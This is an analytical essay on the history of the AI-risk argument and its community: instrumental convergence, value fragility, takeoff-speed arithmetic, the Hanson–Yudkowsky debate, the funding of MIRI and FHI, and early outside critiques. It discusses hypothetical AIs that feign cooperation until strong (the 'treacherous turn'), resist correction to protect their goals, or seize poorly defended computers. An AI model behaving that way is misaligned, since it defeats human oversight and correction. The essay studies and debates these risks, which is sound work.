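Giving a machine a modest goal might not make it safe. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then build better instruments to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it will continue, and it may gather more resources to do so. A designer could try to prevent this by penalising every action, or by making the machine stop once it is 99% sure. Omohundro was sceptical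 about simple barriers. If programmers made a machine feel revulsion at changing its own code, he said, it might build other machines to run the changed code instead.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Against “AI Risk”* (2012) raised a different objection. He could imagine a program that finds mathematical proofs far better than any person but has no goals concerning the physical world. Such a program might be indifferent to being unplugged. Another participant replied that somebody could use ideas from its design in a system that does affect the world. That may well be true, but the danger would then come from what people later do with the design, and they might choose not to build such a system.

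Without instrumental convergence, a superintelligence with strange goals might be useless or annoying rather than dangerous. If the thesis holds, good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, because a machine with strange goals would also have reason to cooperate while it is weak, as in the paperclip story. Bostrom later called the moment when such a machine stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

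### What happens when a goal leaves something out

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a machine given a nearly complete description of human values might turn out no better than one given a poor description. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing repeatedly. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, although he said he did not know whether this was possible.

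The argument involves two claims about human value. The first is that it is complex, so no short rule captures it. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake. According to the article, nobody could write the list as one page of computer code, but proving this would require first settling what makes something valuable. The second claim is that value is fragile, so leaving out one part can destroy nearly all of it.

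Human values can be complex without being fragile. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of effort between pleasure P and novelty N, and its makers forgot to include novelty in its goal. It sets P = 100 and N = 0. If the true value of a future is P + N, the mistake does no harm, since every division gives 100. If the true value is P × N, the future is worth zero, although an even division would have made it worth 2,500. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because novelty and consciousness do seem to multiply the worth of other things.

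By the same arithmetic, the danger comes mainly from leaving something out, and getting the proportions slightly wrong may do little harm. If the makers remember novelty but overrate it a little, so that the machine chooses N = 55 and P = 45, the result is 2,475, only 1% below the best.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that any successful mind would need something like boredom, since a mind that keeps repeating itself learns nothing. He answered that an efficient machine would explore only as much as was useful and then use the best option it had found, over and over. This works for a machine without rivals. In a world of competing machines and changing conditions, one that stopped exploring might lose its place, and curiosity might survive because it is useful. (It would not follow that anything else people value survives with it.)

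The essay illustrates its claim better than it supports it. Yudkowsky wrote that the conclusion depended on 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and that summarising the defence would take more than a day, so an outsider who wanted to test the claim in 2009 had hundreds of posts to read. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an academic conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011).

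If human values turned out to be simple, or robust to small errors in how they were specified, an approximate goal would be good enough. It would also be good enough if a machine could learn the missing parts from people, but the machine would have to keep accepting corrections, and one that protects its present goals would resist them.

### The exponent nobody had measured

Mistakes matter less when there is time to fix them, so a great deal depends on speed. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom had suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". A simple equation shows what such a guess assumes:

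dI/dt = k · I^a

Here I is the machine's intelligence, which for this purpose can mean how fast it does AI research, and dI/dt is how quickly I grows. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent a describes how strongly each improvement helps with the next. With k = 1 and a starting level of 1, three values of a give very different futures:

| Exponent a | I at time t | I at time 1 | Time taken by the first three doublings |
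|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | grows without limit as t approaches 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 |

Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", from which Goertzel quotes a long passage, describes the case a = 2. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of research. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. This result depends on the unstated assumption that every doubling requires the same amount of research. If each one required twice as much as the last, the machines' extra speed would only offset the extra work, so every doubling would take two years and a would be 1. If each required four times as much as the last, every doubling would take twice as long as the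 one before.

An exponent above 1 does not guarantee a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion that is over in days. With a = 1.1, growth reaches infinity only at time 10, which is a century away if k makes one unit of time a decade. A real machine would also run short of energy and materials long before it reached infinity. But the dispute over takeoff was mostly about the exponent, which nobody had measured. Measuring it would have required a record of machines improving machines with little human help, and no such record existed in 2008.

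### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of Bostrom's institute. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly and greatly improving itself.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated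 the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never came close to taking over anything, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

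His larger case came from economic history. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He estimated that the economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, and he thought another such change could make it double within weeks. He expected many firms to share in this growth because they buy from each other, copy each other and follow common standards, and because the advantages of early farmers and industrialists had also spread to others.

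Yudkowsky rejected farming and industry as precedents and looked to evolution instead. Human brains have much the same basic design as chimpanzee brains but are roughly three times as large. Animal brains had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, but natural selection produced this difference in only a few million, and humans took over the planet. He inferred that a modest change in a mind's design can enormously increase its power. Engelbart's tools had left his team's brains unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements, which Yudkowsky called "recursivity".

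Hanson listed fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, such as how easily information leaks and how much early wins help with later ones. Yudkowsky accepted them all after Hanson reworded a sentence, and added several more. One was that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

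Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Yet Hanson, one of the community's best-informed critics, agreed that the impact and risk of machine intelligence were already worth considering, and that some people should work on making it friendly. His agreement weakens the charge of disproportion, at least in its crude form.

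Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could show that his precedents were the right ones. Hanson had at most three cases, and he accepted that long-term trends are only suggestive. He also conceded that one very old innovation had won completely, because the present form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. He believed that leakier information was the main reason later winners had shared more, but this was an interpretation, and he could not test whether it would hold for AI. Yudkowsky admitted that his way of reasoning about causes gave rough conclusions without dates or rates. Near the end of the debate, his post *What I Think, If Not Why* listed his positions without defending them.

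His evolutionary case also supports a slower rise in power than the one he inferred from it. People with modern brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years before farming, and much of their power came later, from knowledge that many people had accumulated and shared. That looks more like Hanson's community of tool builders than like one mind improving itself alone.

### Thorstad's objection and a reply

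The philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputed the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it far exceeds human intelligence. He called this claim extraordinary and argued that its defenders had not provided the evidence it needs.

One of his reasons was that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another was that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. If machines did 90% of the steps in research a thousand times faster and the other 10% at the old speed, research would be only about ten times faster overall. He also pointed to physical limits on hardware and to evidence that exponential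 growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

A defender can reply using the same chip figures. Research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, while chip density doubled some twenty times, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the researchers' speed, it would have taken only about 57% as long as the last, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8 in the growth equation. Human researchers did not speed up because, as Yudkowsky had said of Engelbart's team, their brains stayed the same. So growth could still explode once machines did the research, even if ideas become harder to find.

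The reply makes the large assumption that each doubling of chip density would speed up research enough to offset the extra work needed for the next. Thorstad's evidence about chess and weather forecasting suggests that twice the computing power does not make a researcher twice as good, and chip factories take time to build however fast the researcher thinks. If each doubling raised research speed by only 10%, it would not cover the extra 15% of work, and doublings would gradually slow down. Thorstad is therefore right that the explosion has not been shown, but the slowing returns on human research do not rule it out. The missing figure is how much research a better machine can do, and measurements on real systems came only after the original debate.

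### If nobody gets far ahead

If Hanson was right that many firms would improve their AIs together over years, people could notice bad behaviour in one system before it became too powerful, and Hibbard's inspectors would have systems to inspect. The argument would then lose its fifth premise and much of the reason for thinking that the first attempt must succeed.

The opening post of *Against "AI Risk"* complained that the community's focus on one sudden disaster could make it look like a doomsday cult. A reply pointed out that Yudkowsky had also discussed the danger of many separate AIs agreeing to divide the universe among themselves and leave nothing for humanity. Hanson trusted law to prevent this. He argued that rich societies do not rob their pensioners because the rules that protect pensioners' property also protect everyone else's. The comparison holds only as long as machines need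 the same rules as people, and machines that could make binding agreements among themselves might not.

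## How the community organised, recruited and paid for itself

Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who developed much of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous by default, also had to find colleagues and money. How they did so matters for the claim that organisations kept the fear alive, because a group that recruits people who already agree with it and depends on donors who share its fear has little reason to change its views.

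### The institutions, 2005–2014

FHI, Bostrom's institute, opened at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The money was a small part of the more than £70 million Martin gave the university. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first three researchers, writes in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject only around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*.

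SIAI's main public event, the Singularity Summit, ran every year from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford and later elsewhere in the Bay Area or in New York. It introduced academics and entrepreneurs to the institute.

The blog Overcoming Bias started in November 2006. Sandberg counts it as part of FHI's outreach and says it was a group blog before it became Hanson's own. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Hanson with founding it in one place and Yudkowsky in another. Yudkowsky, who had written much of Overcoming Bias, set up LessWrong in February 2009 as a community site where readers could post their own essays.

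In 2012 SIAI turned its "Rationality Group" into the Center for Applied Rationality, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge. The Cambridge centre's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI, where he had been the administrator. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. It organised conferences on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from its first round of grants.

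These organisations had many people in common. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, gave money to SIAI and co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes and wrote for the book Bostrom co-edited on the subject. So when several institutes warned about AI, an outsider might have counted several independent judgements when there were only one or two.

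### Essays as a way of finding people

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that SIAI needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book about rationality to attract talented people. He first wrote a long series of blog posts, which readers call the Sequences. He had finished the series by April 2009, and it later became a book.

The Sequences cover ordinary mistakes in reasoning as well as AI. Someone with no interest in AI could start reading for the advice and come to trust the author before reaching the argument about superintelligence. From 2009 SIAI also ran a Visiting Fellows Program, in which people came for several weeks to work on friendly AI and rationality. The program became one of the main ways the institute found researchers, and many of the fellows had first heard of SIAI through LessWrong.

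Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction about scientific thinking, in instalments. The *Timeline* reports that, according to later surveys, the story was an early point of contact for at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013.

Because the community recruited people who were persuaded by its essays, agreement among its members is weak evidence that they were right. Suppose 100,000 people read the essays and one in a thousand finds the argument about AI convincing enough to get involved. The institute then has 100 recruits who all agree, and it never hears from most of the other 99,900. The same is true of any vocation that people join out of conviction, including environmental campaigning and the priesthood. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but critics are entitled to judge it on its merits, regardless of how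 many members accept it.

The essays also taught readers to look for errors in their own thinking, which suggests that the aim was not to keep them from doubting. This does not show whether readers applied the lesson to the danger from AI.

FHI recruited more like a university department, but it too selected for temperament. Sandberg says it offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them, partly because Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone. He thought this favoured people who loved the work over careerists. It could also have put pressure on researchers who reached unwelcome conclusions, though the contract terms and renewal rate are not evidence that it did. FHI did at least begin to wind down one subject, cognitive enhancement, around 2010. Academics and the public were still interested in it, but FHI's members had concluded that it would matter less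 in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

### Who paid

In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected to rely on Silicon Valley millionaires, and eventually he did. The investor Peter Thiel began supporting SIAI with a matching offer in December 2005 and joined its board of advisors two months later. The *Timeline* dates several of the institute's larger sources of money:

| Date | Amount | Donor |
|---|---|---|
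| December 2005 – February 2006 | up to $100,000, matching other gifts | Peter Thiel |
| December 2010 – January 2011 | up to $125,000, matching other gifts | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans |
| 2016 | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Open Philanthropy |

These figures come from fundraising drives and grants, so they show the change of scale but not the institute's income in any year. If other donors gave enough to claim Thiel's full match, the first drive raised $200,000. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had taken a reported $118,803, more than Thiel's entire match. The institute made the intern its chief compliance officer within months, and by the following April she was chief operating officer. Her fast rise suggests a small organisation with weak controls.

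Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that works with the foundation Good Ventures, changed the finances of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after reviewing its research. It records a two-year grant of $2,652,500 for general support and $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy's total as $15.9 million. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is next among recent donors with $5.4 million, and Tallinn's total is $1.6 million. These figures include matching funds, so they overstate what some donors gave. MIRI has had 4,813 contributors, but the few at the top matter far more than the rest. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among donors of at least $500,000.

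FHI's funding grew in a similar way. Of the money from its main funders before 2016, about 60% came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Sandberg's figures for these funders add up to a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the main funders had given in FHI's first decade. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, up from four.

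### Did they live off the threat?

In one sense MIRI obviously did, because a donor who stopped believing in the danger would have had little reason to give.

The dates make it hard to argue that the founders exaggerated the danger to raise money. Yudkowsky was designing safeguards by 2001, and by 2004 he thought that a careless project would kill everyone. Thiel's first matching offer came more than a year later, and the multimillion-dollar grants more than a decade later. SIAI began as an optimistic project to build a superintelligence quickly, and nothing suggests that donors asked it to become more pessimistic.

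FHI moved towards AI before the large grants for it existed. For its first ten years the institute had, if anything, a financial reason to study other things. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong complaint that a shortage of unrestricted money forced FHI to chase academic grants and do work it considered less important. The EU paid for research on enhancement, and Amlin paid for research on whether insurers that all use the same catastrophe models might fail together.

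These dates are weaker evidence about the people who arrived after 2015. By then a young researcher could hope for a salary from an institute whose funders believed in the danger, and such funders may prefer applicants who believe in it too. A field can fill up with worried people without anyone being dishonest, because they are the ones who apply and get hired.

MIRI's sale of the Singularity Summit in December 2012 may be only weak evidence against the accusation. An organisation that depended on public alarm would be foolish to give up its largest public event and turn to mathematics, but MIRI depended mainly on a few rich donors, whom it could reach without a conference, so the sale may have done little harm to its funding. Donation totals cannot settle the stronger claim, that MIRI kept the fear alive, because that depends on its conduct.

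### An "epistemic community"

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to describe how the wider field sustains itself. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four co-authors asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain what they call the "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It includes effective altruists, who try to measure and maximise the good they do, and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future.

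They analysed the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its safety research papers, and its prize competitions. They used an imaginary student to show how these fit together. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about AI, and chooses a career in reducing its risks. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

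*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography. It says Ahmed and her co-authors found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence on policy, as well as a risk of monoculture, with too many people thinking alike.

All this fits how SIAI recruited, although the study mostly concerns a later and much richer field. Its main weakness as support for the charge of paranoia is that it doesn't compare AI safety with other fields. Economists and climate scientists also have career ladders, prizes, jargon and reputations, and their communities reinforce themselves too. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded parallel communities, including researchers in "AI ethics" who concentrate on present harms, so their study cannot show whether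 AI safety is more closed than neighbouring fields. One way to find out would be to check how often each field's prizes go to work that contradicts its main beliefs.

Ahmed's view sounds harsher in the notes to her interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, though the programme's wording may be blunter than hers. According to the notes, she explains that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and that much of it is rooted in American hostility to China. Fear of China is a poor explanation of how the community began, since in 1999 Yudkowsky was prepared to move his project to China if American regulators got in the way. It may well matter in recent arguments about who will build AGI first.

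The replies have been rather thin. *Epistemic Norms* accepts the description but objects that the study sets no minimum standards for research. It would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can check claims even if the community stays close-knit. This is a sensible answer to insulation, but it would help less with checking claims about machines that nobody has built. On LessWrong, a post with the study's abstract and introduction drew three comments, none of which disputed a finding. One reader could not find the main point, another suggested better formatting, and the poster explained that the paper was someone else's.

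*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers concerned about existential risk got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

### The argument from ancestry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, criticised the ideas themselves. They coined the acronym TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, expands it as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. (Extropianism was an optimistic branch of transhumanism, and cosmists look forward to humanity's spread through space.) In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics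 tradition. According to the part of the abstract reprinted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Aggregated News*, they believe many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, such as racism and ableism, remain.

The community's links with transhumanism are well documented. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist group. Yudkowsky sent his plan for a superintelligence to their mailing list, and SIAI sponsored transhumanist conferences in 2004 and 2005. Torres found a message that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in 1996, at the age of 23, in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published the message himself in January 2023, when he learned that others were about to, with an apology in which he called it disgusting. Critics took the message and the apology as evidence that longtermism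 had eugenic motives. Oxford investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

The argument that this ancestry makes the community's claims wrong is much weaker. None of the five premises of the argument for danger by default is about race, heredity or the improvement of human beings. Rejecting transhumanism entirely doesn't change whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist being switched off. Ancestry matters more for questions of value, such as which future counts as good and who gets to decide. A community with so narrow a background has reason to distrust its own instincts on those questions.

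Gebru and Torres make a second argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. They say engineers can test a system with a specific use against standard principles, but nobody can properly test "AGI" for safety because it has no clear definition. Yampolskiy similarly thinks developers may never be able to prove such a machine safe. He concludes that the danger deserves more research, while Gebru and Torres ask why anyone treats building AGI as an unquestioned goal. Their criticism is aimed partly at companies that promise "safe AGI", and it applies better to those companies than to MIRI, which spent years warning that nobody knew how to build AGI safely.

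### The end of FHI

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, for reasons the two sides disagreed about. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg calls this a gradual suffocation. The institute's staff had a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it once took to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

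In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the journalist Tom Ough reported Oxford's statement on the closure. The university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research, had decided to close FHI after doing so, and recognised the institute's contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. He had asked whether the 1996 email played a part, and the university said no. The email did not help, but it cannot have started the trouble, because the freeze began more than two years before it came out.

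Former members of FHI accept part of the blame, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty's grievances were often small. One was about a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill.

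Neither side said that Oxford had found the work on AI alarmist or unsound. An academic in another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't think much of FHI, which may have made the decision easier. But the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future and published in a more conventional academic style, survived in the same faculty.

FHI did not close for lack of money. Much of its £13.3 million grant was never spent, because of the hiring freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to recruit. Its AI governance programme had left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and become an independent organisation. Other former staff went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, where many kept working on the same problems.

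## 2009–2012: the first verdicts from outside

Until 2009 the most detailed criticism of friendly AI research came from individuals such as Hibbard and Hanson. From 2009 to 2012 a panel of AI researchers, a former colleague of Yudkowsky's, two magazine writers and a charity evaluator also examined the research. All had serious doubts, though about different things, and none dismissed the subject.

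### The AI researchers' panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. None of the 25 came from SIAI or FHI. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes.

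In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. One group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation themselves. The closest they came was to remark that AI had progressed steadily and that researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. This is a reason to doubt that an explosion was near, but it is little evidence of how dangerous one would be.

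The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on the likelihood and risks of its different versions. The panel thought an intelligence explosion improbable, but it did not object in principle to preparing for a danger nobody had yet seen. It knew of no malicious software that used AI to learn about its victims, but it considered this a nearer danger and recommended working on defences before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

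SIAI's overview the following year partly avoids the panel's criticism. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that it was not their job to foretell whether it would go well or badly. This answers anyone who thought SIAI was announcing a date, but not those who doubted there would be an explosion at all.

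About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist, and that the panel saw no great urgency. He then reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This progress was evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but had little to do with what goals it would have. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a longer project to the panel.

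### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was only partly an outsider. In 2008 SIAI and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, and he took the title of director of research at SIAI. OpenCog was the only research he directed there. When SIAI later decided the project no longer fitted its aims, he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

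In October 2010 he published an essay on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", which also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute had been telling him they hoped his project would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being completely sure of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

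Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he could not find a clear argument that it probably would, so he put one together from four claims. Two of them, that human values are fragile and that a hard takeoff is fairly likely, were familiar from Yudkowsky's essays. The third was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The fourth was that a hard takeoff of an AGI without a provably friendly design would very probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

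Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible, but it is the least useful of the four because nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. He doubted the rest. Human values had changed throughout history and already took many forms, which suggested to him that they were fairly robust. He expected a hard takeoff only after somebody had built an AGI that was obviously as intelligent as a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion about how a takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

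He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine may differ from the model. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise goal, and he suspected that any AGI efficient enough to run on real computers would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then decide whether to continue or pause.

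Someone who thinks a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone has an excellent reason not to start it, even if they don't think disaster is likely. Goertzel admitted that he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt the word "highly" in the Scary Idea, but also a reason not to go ahead. He replied that delay kills people too, because advanced AI could cure diseases, and joked that anyone who held it back was killing his grandmother. This is a fair point about the harm of delay, but it relies on an estimate of AI's benefits, which is no easier to make than an estimate of its danger.

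Goertzel added that most knowledgeable futurists who had encountered SIAI's view rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom. He may have been too quick to include Bostrom. Five years later, Goertzel summarised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as arguing that AI was potentially a major existential risk, and that governments should regulate it heavily or perhaps allow only approved researchers to work on it.

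In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, began a public exchange with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with points they agreed on, including that powerful technology had put humanity on a risky course.

### Ice cream and ethics

In 2011 Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman attacked the notion of friendliness itself in *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis. Following Yudkowsky, they defined a friendly machine as one that does what people ask, causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of personal environment, and tries to prevent these things. They noted that this was almost the same as the first two laws Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots.

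Suppose a friendly robot is looking after a child who asks for ice cream. The definition seems to allow it, but the robot knows that fat and sugar are bad for children, and that too little fat is also bad. If refused, the child may be very sad, or may start eating without permission, in which case the robot must decide how much force to use. In a harder case, an armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone and can stop him only by shooting first. The definition forbids both shooting and standing by, and the right choice may change if the man turns out to be a police officer.

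Keiper and Schulman argued that more computing power would help a robot predict the outcomes of its choices, but not judge how much each outcome is worth. They concluded that people would have to "solve all of ethics" before anyone could guarantee that robots would behave ethically. They found most friendly AI theorists astonishingly ignorant of the two thousand years of philosophy on the subject.

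The objection works well against short lists of rules. But Keiper and Schulman did not discuss coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to leave the weighing of outcomes to people's extrapolated wishes. The proposal shifts the problem to those wishes but does not solve it, because people might still disagree about the gunman after any amount of reflection.

A human babysitter also decides about ice cream without having solved ethics, and a wrong decision does little harm. The community's main concern was human extinction, which is wrong under almost every ethical theory, so a machine could avoid the worst outcome and still be a mediocre judge of dilemmas. Keiper and Schulman's criticism of the demand for a guarantee is stronger. In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped for a perfect machine that would be right about friendliness even when all its programmers were wrong, and nobody could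 easily check such a machine.

### A charity evaluator looks at SIAI

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, became interested in SIAI because people kept asking for its opinion. In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's leaders, wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think SIAI was a good place to give money (GiveWell 2010). He later interviewed SIAI's staff and debated the issue with Jaan Tallinn, an SIAI donor.

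Karnofsky (2012) posted a long review of SIAI on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend SIAI, but the arguments were his own. He thought SIAI's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely.

Karnofsky's reason was that he expected even a carefully designed friendly AI to be extremely dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that SIAI had built a superintelligence and had an apparently airtight argument that its utility function was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked this argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if SIAI switched it on. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai pointing out that cryptographers still publish flawed security proofs after decades of practice, and sometimes prove the wrong thing because their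 definition of security is faulty. A friendly AI could fail in either of these ways, or it could have the right goal but a mistaken picture of the world. Karnofsky's underlying point was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was extremely hard. If no safer kind of AI was available, he argued, Karnofsky had shown only that theory could reduce the danger without removing it, which SIAI had always said. Suppose an AGI built without any theory of friendliness is certain to cause disaster, and one built with the theory has a 90% chance of doing so. The theory would then prevent disaster one time in ten, which makes it worth having. But this doesn't justify switching the machine on if people could build something safer or not build it at all.

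### Tools and agents

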